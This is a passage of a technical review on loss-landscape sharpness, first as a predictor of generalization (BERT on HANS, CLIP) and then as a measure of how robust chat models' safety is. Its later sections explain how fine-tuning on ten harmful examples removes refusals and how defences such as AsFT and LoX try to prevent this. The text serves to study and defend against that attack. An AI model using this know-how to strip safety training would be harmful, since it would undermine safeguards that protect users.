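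Perturbing the weights can also help for reasons unrelated to flatness. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM suppresses features the network has already learned well, which gives it more opportunity to learn others. A network that recognizes birds by shape as well as background would classify landbirds over water more accurately, even if its minimum were sharp.

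An experiment by Kim and colleagues partly supports this idea. They trained networks on digits that could be identified by either colour or shape, then tested them with the colour removed. Accuracy was 57.4 percent after ordinary training, 61.4 percent with group DRO and 69.2 percent with ASGDRO, so the networks trained with ASGDRO had learned more about shape. But adaptive SAM reached only 57.1 percent, so the perturbation alone did not balance the features.

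The large gains of SharpDRO on noisy images and G2-SAM on coloured digits are harder to attribute to reweighting, because group DRO also reweights, but they could still come from regularization in general. Ji and colleagues note that group DRO can overfit the few examples of a rare group. Stronger weight decay or earlier stopping might therefore help as much as a weight perturbation. A fair comparison would add each of these regularizers to group DRO and tune them with equal care. To test sharpness itself, researchers could train several models to the same loss on the rare group but with different sharpness, and check whether the flatter ones make fewer errors on new examples of that group.

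## Fifty BERT models that differ only in random seed

Andriushchenko and colleagues came close to such a test with fine-tuned language models. They took 50 models with almost the same training and the same standard test accuracy but very different error rates on harder examples, and checked whether the flatter models made fewer errors.

### The models and the test sets

The models come from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer from Google, 100 times on MNLI. The task in MNLI (short for MultiNLI) is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MNLI's own test examples ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 percent.

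The same models differed widely in accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests for reliance on superficial cues. A model can do well on MNLI by guessing that one sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the other's words. HANS includes pairs where this guess is wrong. In the lexical overlap set, both sentences contain the same words in a different order. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. In the subsequence set, the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first, but "the judge near the clerk laughed" does not imply "the clerk laughed". In the constituent set, the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, but "if the clerk slept, the judge laughed" does not imply "the clerk slept".

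Andriushchenko and colleagues picked 50 of the 100 models at random and tested them on the HANS pairs where the cue leads to the wrong answer. Error rates on the lexical overlap pairs ranged from 45 to 95 percent. HANS has only two possible answers, so most of that range is worse than random guessing.

Most studies of sharpness compare models trained with different settings, any of which might affect both sharpness and errors. These 50 models share their architecture, data and learning rate, so none of these can explain a correlation between sharpness and errors.

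### Measuring sharpness and correlation

The main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness with a separate limit on every weight:

$$|\delta_i|\le\rho\,|w_i|\quad\text{for every }i$$

At the radius of 0.0005 used for the main result, no weight could change by more than 0.05 percent of its own size. Auto-PGD searched for the most damaging change within these limits, using batches of 256 MNLI training examples. Each of its 20 steps moved every weight in the direction that raised the loss, by an amount proportional to the weight's size.

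To compare sharpness with errors, Andriushchenko and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. For $M$ models with errors $E_i$ and sharpness values $S_i$, it is

$$\tau=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(E_i-E_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(S_i-S_j)$$

A pair of models counts as $+1$ if the sharper one makes more errors and as $-1$ if it makes fewer, and $\tau$ is the average over all pairs. It equals 1 if the models are in the same order by sharpness as by error, $-1$ if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.04 means that the sharper model made more errors in 52 percent of them.

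Kendall's correlation uses only the order of the models, so it can detect a curved relationship that always rises or always falls. But it gives two models that differ by a hundredth of a point the same weight as two that differ by 50 points. Many pairs have nearly equal errors on MNLI, so much of the ranking there is due to chance, and the HANS results are more informative.

### Sharper models made slightly fewer errors

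The correlation between worst-case sharpness and error was never above 0.04 in the main experiment, even on lexical overlap, where there was plenty of variation to predict. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that sharpness is not useful for telling these models apart. Their appendix also has results for average-case sharpness, which they measured with 100 random weight changes per batch:

| Sharpness measure | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
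|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, radius 0.0005, normalized logits | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.21 |
| Worst-case, radius 0.0005, raw logits | 0.04 | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Average-case, radius 0.2, normalized logits | −0.37 | −0.48 | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| Average-case, radius 0.2, raw logits | −0.34 | −0.58 | −0.39 | 0.16 |

If sharpness and error were unrelated, the correlation for 50 models would have a standard deviation of

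$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2M+5)}{9M(M-1)}}\approx0.10$$

By that standard, the worst-case results are mostly noise. The correlation of $-0.58$ is not, even allowing for the 48 correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues computed on these models. Under random weight changes of up to 20 percent, the sharper model made fewer errors on lexical overlap in 79 percent of pairs. At a radius of 0.4, the correlation shrank to $-0.16$. So the conclusion that sharpness cannot distinguish the models holds for the worst-case measure but is too strong for the average-case one. By that measure, sharper models tended to make fewer errors, which is the opposite of what flat-minimum theory predicts.

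The worst-case measure may have failed partly because the models were not at a minimum. Da Silva and colleagues measured a gap of about 10.5 points between test and training error on 35 of these models. With test error of about 16 percent, that implies training error of about 5 percent, well above the 1 percent limit that Andriushchenko and colleagues used in their small-scale experiments to keep the slope from dominating.

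### Two clusters of models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found something that predicts HANS errors better. They took the same 100 models and evaluated the MNLI loss along the straight line between every two of them. The barrier between models $w$ and $w'$ is the most by which the loss on the line exceeds a straight interpolation of the losses at its ends:

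$$B(w,w')=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha w+(1-\alpha)w'\big)-\alpha L(w)-(1-\alpha)L(w')\Big]$$

Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any segment of the line between them. Grouping the models by distance produced two clusters, with lower barriers within each cluster than between them. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6 percent accuracy on lexical overlap, compared with 30.1 percent in the larger one. On MNLI, the averages were 83.9 and 84.4 percent, respectively. They interpret the larger cluster as models that are sensitive to sentence structure and the smaller one as models that treat a sentence as an unordered set of words.

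They also measured worst-case sharpness as Keskar and colleagues define it and found it a poor predictor. Their search was much longer, at 8,192 gradient updates, so the weak correlations in the 50-model study are unlikely to be due only to an inadequate search.

The clusters might help explain the odd signs in the table. Models in the smaller cluster do worse on MNLI and lexical overlap but tend to do better on the constituent set. If they were also flatter under random noise, the correlations would be negative on MNLI and lexical overlap and positive on the constituent set, as they are. Neither group of researchers checked whether these models are flatter. The clusters could not be the full explanation, because only about 6 of 50 randomly chosen models would come from the smaller one, so only about a fifth of the pairs would contain models from different clusters. To reach $-0.58$, the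 trend would also have to exist within the clusters.

Cluster membership is less practical than sharpness because computing it requires comparing the model with others. Comparing all pairs of the 100 models took 114 hours of GPU time. The clustering may also be specific to BERT. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining, did better on lexical overlap and showed no clear clusters.

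### CLIP models and the learning rate

In image models, the correlation between sharpness and error on shifted data was often clearly negative. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on the ImageNet photograph collection with randomly chosen learning rates, training lengths and other settings. Across all 72 models, the correlation between worst-case sharpness and error on ordinary ImageNet test photographs was 0.20 at the main radius, with raw logits. On unfamiliar images, flatter models generally did worse. The correlation was $-0.51$ for artistic renditions of the same objects, $-0.58$ for photographs selected because they fool classifiers, and $-0.18$ for sketches.

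Andriushchenko and colleagues think the learning rate is responsible. Models fine-tuned with a high learning rate were flatter and had also moved further from the original CLIP, whose features work well on unfamiliar images because CLIP learned them from far more data than ImageNet contains. A high learning rate would therefore make a model both flatter and worse on shifted data, without the flatness itself causing the worse performance.

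There is a simple reason for a high learning rate to produce flat solutions. Suppose the weights are a distance $a$ from a minimum along an eigenvector with curvature $\lambda$. The slope there is $\lambda a$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

$$a-\eta\lambda a=(1-\eta\lambda)\,a$$

The distance shrinks only if $\lambda<2/\eta$. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore makes any minimum with a curvature above 20 unstable, while a rate of 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200. This argument applies to plain gradient descent and ordinary curvature. The evidence for adaptive sharpness is experimental. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and higher learning rates tended to give lower adaptive sharpness.

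High learning rates often help networks trained from scratch, so sharpness can predict errors well in that setting and badly in fine-tuning. Even among networks trained from scratch, the correlation between sharpness and error depended on which models were compared. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), the sharper ones made more errors. Across all of the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 with normalized logits and $-0.36$ with raw logits. For the vision transformers, it fell as low as $-0.68$. These networks all had training errors of at most 1 percent, so distance from a minimum is an unlikely explanation for these results.

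The link between learning rate and curvature also appears in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* defines critical sharpness as $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. To find $\eta_c$, one doubles or halves a trial learning rate until the loss crosses its current value, then narrows the range by bisection. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives. In OLMo-2, critical sharpness fell early in training, then rose through the rest of pretraining and the following stage as the learning rate came down. Two checkpoints of one model can therefore differ in sharpness largely because the developer saved them at different points in the learning-rate schedule.

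All 50 BERT models had the same learning rate, so it cannot explain the results. But this also means the models did not vary in learning rate, the property that sharpness had tracked most reliably elsewhere.

### When the best measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues use a diagonal linear network to show why no single definition of sharpness should be expected to work everywhere. This is the simple network described earlier, with coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, and it predicts $\sum_i x_i\beta_i$ from inputs $x_i$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the squared loss at a minimum has a separate block of second derivatives for each pair $(u_i,v_i)$:

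$$2\begin{pmatrix}v_i^2&u_iv_i\\u_iv_i&u_i^2\end{pmatrix}$$

Now let the permitted change in $u_i$ be proportional to $\sqrt{|u_i/v_i|}$ and the change in $v_i$ to $\sqrt{|v_i/u_i|}$. (The paper has these two scales the wrong way round.) This is a variant of adaptive sharpness, and rescaling the weights does not affect it either. The rescaled block has $2|\beta_i|$ in both diagonal positions and $\pm2|\beta_i|$ in the other two, so its eigenvalues are $4|\beta_i|$ and 0. Adding the eigenvalues for all pairs gives the average case, with noise of relative size $\rho$ on each weight, and taking the largest gives the worst case:

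$$S_{\text{avg}}\approx2\rho^2\sum_i|\beta_i|,\qquad S_{\max}\approx2\rho^2\max_i|\beta_i|$$

Average-case sharpness is proportional to the L1 norm of the solution, the sum of its absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness is proportional to its largest coefficient. As with the squared coefficients earlier, a solution of 3, 0 and 0 is flatter on average than one of 2, 2 and 2 but sharper in the worst case. If only a few inputs matter much, a low L1 norm is a good sign, so average-case sharpness should predict errors better. Worst-case sharpness should do better if all the inputs matter about equally.

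The case of interest has many perfect solutions to choose between, which happens only when there are fewer examples than coefficients. The assumption about the inputs cannot hold exactly in that case, so the formulas are approximations. In 200 networks trained on a problem where 90 percent of the true coefficients were zero, the approximation to the L1 norm was close, and average-case sharpness had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. Da Silva and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 networks and the usual worst-case adaptive measure and got a correlation of $-0.68$, so the networks that were flattest by this measure tended to have the highest test loss.

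Researchers can work out which measure fits the data for this small network, but nobody knows what the equivalent of the L1 norm would be for a fine-tuned language model, or whether it would be the same for refusals as for film reviews.

### Newer measures

Later work has mostly tried to improve the measure. Across 35 BERT models, da Silva and colleagues found that their measure, corrected for symmetries, correlated positively with the gap between training and test error on MNLI, and more strongly than chance would usually produce. But that gap varied by only about half a percentage point, and they did not test the measure on HANS. We therefore still don't know whether a better measure could identify the models that rely on superficial cues.

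Pairing sharpness with a measure of model complexity gives better results in image classifiers. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* takes pairs of models in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and tests the prediction that this model has the smaller gap between test and training loss. In convolutional networks without normalization layers, with the length of the weight vector as the complexity measure, the prediction was wrong for 49.5 percent of pairs when sharpness was the Hessian trace. It was wrong for 3.4 percent when sharpness was the rise in loss under random changes of about half of each weight's size.

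This large improvement suggests that many earlier studies used perturbations that were too small. But the count leaves out every pair in which one model is flatter and the other simpler, and one type of network stayed at about 31 percent even with the complexity measure that worked best overall. That measure is the overall size of the logits, which may predict the loss gap simply because larger logits can widen it. If a network classifies all its training images correctly, doubling its logits lowers its training loss and raises its loss on the test images it gets wrong, without changing the number of errors. Larger perturbations did not help with BERT, where the correlation with HANS errors mostly weakened as the radius increased from 0.2 to 0.4.

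Some researchers respond to the negative results with a weaker claim, that flatness is sufficient for good performance but not necessary. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025), which proposes another measure, attributes much of the doubt about sharpness to sharp models that generalize well, and such models are consistent with the weaker claim. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested this claim, by checking whether the flattest models in each set were among the best. They found no consistent support for it, and the flatter CLIP models were often among the worst on shifted data.

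There is less evidence about the methods people now use to fine-tune large language models. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the correlation between sharpness and generalization has "barely been discussed" for LoRA, one of the most common methods.

### Errors on new data and damage from further training

One argument for using sharpness to find fragile refusals is that the BERT and CLIP studies tested a different prediction. They kept the weights fixed and changed the inputs, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights and may affect requests that the model already handles well. Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when the weights change, so it relates more directly to this kind of damage than to errors on new inputs.

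The reply is correct but limited. A model could answer every HANS question wrongly and keep giving the same answers through long further training, so a correlation of 0.04 between sharpness and HANS errors does not show that sharpness fails to predict forgetting. The learning-rate confound is also weaker in a comparison of two data groups within one model, since both went through the same training schedule.

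However, developers need a model to refuse new dangerous requests after fine-tuning, and the harmful scores in the VAA experiments came from new requests. A model might learn to refuse by recognizing certain words, much as the weaker BERT models learned to rely on word overlap. It could then keep refusing the safety examples under large weight changes and still fail to refuse a rephrased request. The reply also doesn't settle which measure to use. Average-case and worst-case sharpness led to different conclusions about the same 50 models, and a study of forgetting would also have to choose between them.

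The OLMo-2 study offers a measure designed for damage. Its relative critical sharpness uses the update direction $d$ from training on one dataset, $F$, and finds the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which a step in that direction raises the loss on other data, $G$. Putting $d$ in place of $\nabla L_F$ in the earlier formula for one step of further training, and finding where the change in loss turns positive, gives a relative sharpness of

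$$\frac{2}{\eta_c}\approx\frac{d^{\top}H_Gd}{\nabla L_G^{\top}d}$$

In the experiment, $F$ was a mixture of mathematics and general web text from pretraining. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative sharpness was about ten times higher for the web text than for other data. The curves for the different kinds of data crossed at about 70 percent web text, which suggested that this mixture would allow the largest learning rate without harming performance on any of them. The researchers then trained the model on a billion tokens of various mixtures. The best compromise between gaining mathematical skill and keeping general knowledge was about 60 percent web text, close to the predicted 70 percent.

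This is encouraging evidence that a measurement at the starting weights can help predict damage in a 7-billion-weight model. Whether curvature explains the result is less clear. The denominator measures how much training on $F$ also helps $G$, and adding web text to the mixture will make the update more helpful for web text. If the curvature along the update stays at 10, raising the slope $\nabla L_G^{\top}d$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers the relative sharpness from 100 to 10. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show which one drove the result.

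The measure would also be hard to apply to harmful fine-tuning. Training on full answers to dangerous requests probably raises the loss on refusals from the first step. In that case $\eta_c$ is zero and the relative sharpness is infinite for every group of safety examples, so the measure cannot rank the groups.

McCoy and colleagues' models would allow a direct test of the reply. One could train each of the 50 models further on the same unrelated task, measure the drop in its MNLI accuracy, and compute the rank correlation between that drop and sharpness. The original learning rate would again be the same for every model. BERT is small enough that this would take little compute. A strong positive correlation would show that sharpness can predict forgetting even where it fails to predict errors on new inputs.

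## Safety under random and chosen weight changes

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured refusals instead of the loss. The researchers added random changes of increasing size to the weights of chat models and gave each altered model harmful requests. The models kept refusing until the changes passed a certain size, then almost completely stopped. The paper calls the safe region around the original weights the safety basin.

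### Random changes scaled to each layer

To choose a direction, they draw a vector $d$ of normal random numbers, split it into one block per layer, and give each block the length of that layer's weights $w_i$:

$$\hat d_i=\frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|w_i\|$$

The altered model has weights $w+\alpha\hat d$, so at $\alpha=0.1$ every layer moves by 10 percent of its own norm. Scaling by layer is coarser than the method Li and colleagues used for image classifiers, which scales each filter separately. Within a layer, large and small weights get noise of the same typical size.

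Peng and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At each step they gave the model the first 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and searched its answers for stock refusal phrases. They counted an answer with no such phrase as a successful attack, so each of the 80 answers accounts for 1.25 percentage points of the attack success rate.

All four models they tested had a basin: Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral (7 billion weights each) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version. They regard the shape as unique to safety because scores on three sets of knowledge questions changed more gradually, but *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports basins for mathematics and coding too.

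### The VISAGE score

VISAGE summarizes the curve as an average safety margin:

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100-\text{ASR}(\alpha)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{ASR}(\alpha)<100$$

ASR is the attack success rate in percent. The published scores are averages over three random directions. In a check on Llama 2, three directions gave nearly the same average as eight.

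The condition at the end of the formula can change the VISAGE score a lot. Suppose two models refuse everything inside their basins and nothing outside. One basin extends to $\alpha=\pm0.1$ and the other to $\pm0.4$. Averaging over every point gives scores of 20 and 80. Leaving out the points where the attack success rate is 100 gives both models a score of 100. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth within the basin and list width as a measure for future work, which suggests that they leave those points out. If so, VISAGE gives little information about how far the weights can safely move.

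To test whether VISAGE predicts the damage from fine-tuning, all the weights of two models were trained for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The attack success rates below are for all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before fine-tuning (%) | After 10 examples (%) | After 50 (%) | After 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.40 | 0.38 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
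| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 0.19 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.04 | 1.15 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.37 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 |

(The fine-tuning table in the paper gives Vicuna a score of 73.26 instead of 77.37. In the opening figure, 73.26 appears to be Llama 2's score for a version of the test with two directions at once, so this may be a copying error. The order is the same either way.)

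### Does VISAGE predict fine-tuning damage?

Llama 2 has the higher VISAGE score and the lower attack success rate at every number of fine-tuning examples tested, and Peng and colleagues conclude that the score successfully measures the risk. But with only two models, a score with no predictive value would rank them correctly half the time. The differences in attack success rate are also small, at 4.0 points after 10 examples, with a standard error of about 2, and 1.3 points after 100. The standard errors reflect only the choice of requests, not variation between training runs, and there was apparently only one run per condition.

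The attack success rate before fine-tuning ranks the two models in the same order as VISAGE, without any perturbation. Showing that VISAGE adds information beyond this rate would require many models that start out equally safe, and fine-tuning sets small enough that some of the models stay partly safe. Ten examples were too many, because both models then complied with more than 85 percent of requests.

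The ranking also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. Llama 3 had no default system prompt, so it received Llama 2's, which stresses safety. The other models kept their own.

| Model | VISAGE, own prompt | VISAGE, no prompt | VISAGE, Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none supplied | 81.10 | 90.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 |
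| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 |

Vicuna scores higher than Mistral when all four models have the same prompt or none. With no prompt, Llama 3's lead over Llama 2 shrinks from 5 points to 0.4. An older version of Mistral's score dropped from 74.11 to 20.78 when Peng and colleagues removed its prompt. VISAGE includes the attack success rate at $\alpha=0$, so a model that is already unsafe without its prompt scores badly even if it tolerates noise well. Reporting the rise from that starting rate would separate noise tolerance from initial safety, much as sharpness measures subtract the starting loss.

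### Answers without refusal words

If a badly damaged model produces nonsense, the keyword test counts the answer as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. At the edges of the range ($\alpha=\pm0.5$), the sample answers from Llama 2 are strings of disconnected words.

Three checks suggest that incoherent output does not cause the basin. At $\alpha=-0.25$, Llama 2 gave a fluent, compliant answer to a harmful request. Its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is, stayed low on 80 ordinary prompts except where $|\alpha|$ exceeded 0.4. The curve was still basin-shaped when Llama Guard 2, a moderation model, judged the answers instead. So the sharp loss of refusals is probably real, but the model may no longer write coherently in up to a fifth of the $\alpha$ range used to compute each VISAGE score.

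The keyword test can also overcount refusals. The pretrained Llama 2, which has had no safety training, sometimes repeated the system prompt, and the test counted the repeated phrases as refusals. For this reason, some recent work uses two measures. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports a refusal-based attack success rate and a harmfulness score from 1 to 5 that another language model assigns.

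The sample answers also show that a model inside the basin can lose other abilities. At $\alpha=0.25$, Llama 2 still refused the harmful request but failed a simple arithmetic problem, saying the question was unclear. At $\alpha=-0.25$, it solved the problem but complied with the harmful request. These answers come from only one pair of prompts, but they suggest that changes of the same size in opposite directions can do different kinds of damage.

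### Why ten examples are enough

A model can keep its refusals under large random weight changes yet lose them after fine-tuning on ten examples. Peng and colleagues explain that fine-tuning moves the model out of the safe basin. Their plots of the weights saved after each epoch show the model moving into the unsafe region. When they added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin, and Llama 2's attack success rate was 0.2 percent.

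This describes what happened but doesn't explain why fine-tuning leaves the basin so quickly, since the basin is by definition the region where the model still refuses. A rough calculation with assumed values shows how small the weight changes may be. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights with a typical size of 0.02, and the learning rate is 0.00002. Five passes through ten examples make at most 50 updates. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less per update, so no weight moves by much more than 0.001, or 5 percent of its typical size. Yet in the sample above, Llama 2 still refused after a random change of 25 percent.

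The fine-tuned model is therefore much closer to the original than the randomly changed one, so the direction of the change must explain the difference in safety. The random change has a total length of about 420, but it is spread over 7 billion dimensions and moves the weights only about 0.005 along any particular direction. The fine-tuning change is at most about 84 long, all of it in the direction set by training. If refusals disappear after a distance of 1 in some direction, the random test will almost certainly miss it, while fine-tuning could cover that distance within a few updates.

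### Along and across the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, therefore choose their directions. Developers often release both a pretrained model and the chat model they made from it, and the difference between the two sets of weights gives what Yang and colleagues call the alignment direction:

$$d_{\text{aligned}}=w_{\text{aligned}}-w_{\text{unaligned}}$$

They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10 to 500 harmful examples and compared the resulting change in weights with this direction. The cosine between the two averaged 0.00063, so the two directions are almost perpendicular. It would be close to −1 if harmful fine-tuning simply undid the safety training.

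Yang and colleagues consider this significant because random directions had a larger cosine, 0.0085. But two random directions in 7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, so 0.0085 is roughly 900 times too large for a comparison of all the weights. They may have compared much smaller sets of numbers, such as the matrices LoRA adds. Either way, the cosines don't show that harmful fine-tuning is exceptional in this respect.

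Their measurements of tolerated distance are more informative. They moved three models along each direction and recorded the largest change at which the model still counted as safe:

| Model | Along the alignment direction | Along the harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call the resulting shape a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and thin across it. The ratios are large enough that the pattern would remain even with considerable measurement error. However, the measure uses the absolute value of the change, so it treats moving further away from the unaligned model the same as moving back toward it. Moving back far enough must remove the refusals, because the path ends at a model with no safety training. The basin is therefore probably long only in the direction away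 from the unaligned model.

Models keep refusing harmful requests over a wide range of random weight changes, even though a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that perpendicular movement is dangerous in general. The danger comes from the particular perpendicular direction that fine-tuning on harmful data produces.

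This affects how one should understand their defence. AsFT adds a penalty to the customer's training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\|C_\perp\Delta w\|^2,\qquad C_\perp=I-\frac{d\,d^{\top}}{\|d\|^2}$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in weights so far, $d$ is the alignment direction, and $C_\perp$ removes the part of the change that lies along $d$. If the cosine between $\Delta w$ and $d$ is 0.00063, that part makes up 0.00063², or 0.00004 percent, of the squared length. The penalty is then practically the same as $\lambda\|\Delta w\|^2$, which just discourages the model from moving far in any direction. (This treats $d$ as one long vector, as a single cosine for the whole model would require.)

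AsFT reduced harmful output in Yang and colleagues' tests. With 10 percent harmful data, Llama 2's average harmful score over four tasks was 35.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.9 with AsFT, and average task accuracy rose from 63.1 to 65.6 percent. Safe LoRA, which projects the finished update onto the alignment direction, scored 14.5. Lisa, which also limits how far the weights drift but changes the training in other ways, scored 10.8 in its better version. None of the six comparison methods simply penalized how far the weights moved. Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing only movement along the alignment direction, and the harmful score stayed high. They take this as evidence that the direction matters, but that movement made up only 0.00004 percent of the squared change, so penalizing it would have almost no effect whether or not the direction matters.

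### A valley along the fine-tuning direction

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, plotted the landscape along the direction in which training on ordinary data moves the model's weights. They safety-trained Llama 2 themselves, using up to 65,600 examples of human preferences between answers. For each weight matrix, they computed the change $\Delta W$ from this training and split it into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered by size. The six largest were enough to reproduce the trained model's refusals.

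LoX, short for low-rank extrapolation, adds more of those components to the finished model:

$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

$\text{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$ is the sum of the $k$ largest components. With $k=6$ and $\alpha=1.25$, those components grow to 2.25 times their original size. The change requires no further training, and a developer can apply it before releasing the weights. AsFT, by contrast, helps only if the developer controls the fine-tuning.

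Perin and colleagues plot the attack success rate over a plane, once for fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions and once for fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems. One axis is the direction in which LoX moves the model, and the other is the average of the directions in which fine-tuning moves the original model and the LoX model. The original model sits in a narrow valley, and fine-tuning moves it out of the valley into an unsafe region. The LoX model sits on a wide, flat area, where a similar move leaves it safe.

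The results after real fine-tuning mostly agree with the picture. LoX lowered the attack success rate from 32 to 9 percent after fine-tuning on Alpaca, from 52 to 7 percent on Dolly (another set of ordinary instructions), from 11 to 0 percent on GSM8K, and from 63 to 9 percent on openly harmful examples. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by only 0.6 points.

LoX did not always improve safety. For a Llama 2 model trained on 22,500 safety examples instead of 65,600, it raised the attack success rate after fine-tuning on one harmful dataset from 69.3 to 81.3 percent. For two Mistral models fine-tuned on Alpaca, it lowered attack success rates of 80 and 69 percent by only 3 points each. Training on GSM8K with a high learning rate removed the benefit, and setting $\alpha$ too high made models produce nonsense.

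The attack success rates are also noisy. Perin and colleagues used 100 requests for most of them, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. They report that after fine-tuning on GSM8K, the rate was 33 percent for the model with the fewest safety examples and 15 percent for the one with the most, but a later table lists 47 and 11 percent for what appear to be the same conditions.

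The plot is limited as evidence about robustness because Perin and colleagues needed the finished fine-tuning runs to choose its second axis, so it can explain damage only after it has occurred. That axis is also an average of two runs, so the fine-tuned models do not lie exactly in the plane. The plot marks the point in the plane nearest to each model, and the attack success rate shown there is for the weights at that point, not those of the fine-tuned model.

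Their models would nevertheless make a good test of VISAGE. All of them had an attack success rate of zero before fine-tuning, so the starting rate cannot predict which ones will stay safe afterward. In the Llama 2 experiments, the models with more safety data lost less safety when fine-tuned on GSM8K. If VISAGE scores also rose with the amount of safety data, that would be stronger evidence for measuring robustness with random noise than two models can provide.

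### Separate landscapes for harmful and ordinary text

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) plotted separate loss landscapes for ordinary text from Alpaca and for harmful text. Unlike the VAA figure, theirs compares each group before and after fine-tuning. They report that fine-tuning Llama 3 changed the structure of the landscape by 20.37 percent for the Alpaca text and by only 1.46 percent for the harmful text. With LoRA, the figures were 71.98 and 12.79 percent.

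They computed the loss on 32 examples at each point of a 20-by-20 grid, moving the weights by up to 0.01 times each of two direction vectors. From the grid they estimated the Laplacian, which is the sum of the curvatures along the two axes. If $h$ is the spacing between points, it is

$$\nabla^2L_{i,j}\approx\frac{L_{i+1,j}+L_{i-1,j}+L_{i,j+1}+L_{i,j-1}-4L_{i,j}}{h^2}$$

The structural difference depends on the correlation between the two models' Laplacians across the grid:

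$$\text{StructDiff}=\big(1-|\operatorname{corr}(\nabla^2L_{\text{base}},\nabla^2L_{\text{tuned}})|\big)\times100\%$$

A difference of 1.46 percent is a correlation of 0.985 in size, and 20.37 percent is a correlation of 0.796.

The measure compares patterns of curvature and ignores their size. If fine-tuning made every curvature ten times larger, the model would be far more sensitive to weight changes, but the structural difference would be zero. Because of the absolute value, it would also be zero if every valley turned into a ridge. A few extreme points can also dominate a correlation. Bach and colleagues describe steep cliffs in the loss on harmful text at similar positions in both models, which could bring the correlation close to 1 even if the rest of the grids differed. Comparing two grids for the same model, each computed with a different set of 32 examples, would show how large a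 difference arises without fine-tuning.

The directions are also hard to interpret. Each is the gradient of the loss with random factors applied to different parameters, and Bach and colleagues state that two such directions are almost perpendicular. That is true if the factors are negative as often as positive, but then each direction is no longer close to the gradient and is just random noise concentrated on the weights where the gradient is large. If the factors are all positive, each direction still points partly along the gradient, but the two are far from perpendicular. If each weight had its own factor, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the cosine between the two directions would be about 0.75, and the two axes of the plot would show nearly the same thing.

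Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's safety mechanisms in place but moves them to less influential regions. Although the landscape was preserved, their models refused harmful requests less often after LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly. The share that received an unsafe answer rose from 1.4 to 25.5 percent in Llama 3.1 and from zero to 24.7 percent in Qwen 2.5.

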